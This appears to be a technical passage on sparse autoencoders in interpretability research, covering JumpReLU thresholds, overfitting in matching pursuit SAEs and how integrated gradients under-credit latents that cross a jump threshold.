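A language model has no step functions, so an encoder with one might find patterns that the model can't use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no sign of this on held-out text. Such text would reveal an SAE that had memorised its training data, but it doesn't always reveal subtler overfitting. *SynthSAEBench* found an example in matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs reconstructed their inputs best but detected the true features poorly. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the variance explained rose while F1 fell. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between feature directions, which are present in every sample, including new ones.

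JumpReLU SAEs instead explained less variance as the overlaps grew, as did the other architectures that pick all their latents in one pass.

The jump also adds less power than it might seem to. Two ordinary ReLU neurons can imitate a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1:

11 · ReLU(z − 1) − 10 · ReLU(z − 1.1)

For z = 2, this gives 11 − 9 = 2, as a JumpReLU would. It differs from a JumpReLU only between 1 and 1.1, where it rises steeply instead of jumping. An MLP could compute something very similar, so the lack of exact steps in a language model isn't a strong objection. Only tests of causal effects could show whether the model does compute something like this.

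### The jump and integrated gradients

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also point out a practical problem with integrated gradients, a method for dividing a change in a network's output among its inputs. The method moves an input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient at points along the way, and multiplies this average by the change in the input. For an ordinary continuous function, the result accounts for the whole change in the output.

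Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1, and its pre-activation moves from 0 to 2, so its activation also goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, which averages to 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in pre-activation, 2, gives an estimated change in activation of 1. The estimate misses half of the actual change because the activation jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and the gradient doesn't include that jump. Averaging over more points along the path doesn't fix this.

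Integrated gradients generally credit a latent with its pre-activation minus its threshold. A ReLU with the same cutoff would return the same value, so the method brings back the subtraction that JumpReLU was meant to remove. Weak activations again lose the largest share: with a threshold of 1, a latent that ends at 1.1 gets credit for only 0.1.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp solves the problem in theory but not necessarily in practice. If the ramp is 0.01 wide, its gradient is 101. The correct answer for the path from 0 to 2 is 2. Ten evenly spaced points on that path are 0.2 apart, so they usually miss the ramp, and the estimate is about 1. About one time in twenty, a point lands on the ramp and the estimate is about 21. Checking whether the path crosses the threshold and adding the missing jump directly would be more reliable.

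The problem arises only when the path passes through an SAE's encoder. If you vary a latent's activation directly and follow its effect through the rest of the language model, the effect crosses no threshold unless there is another SAE further on. Anthropic's attribution graphs also avoid the problem, because their edges add up to a latent's pre-activation, which is its value before the jump.
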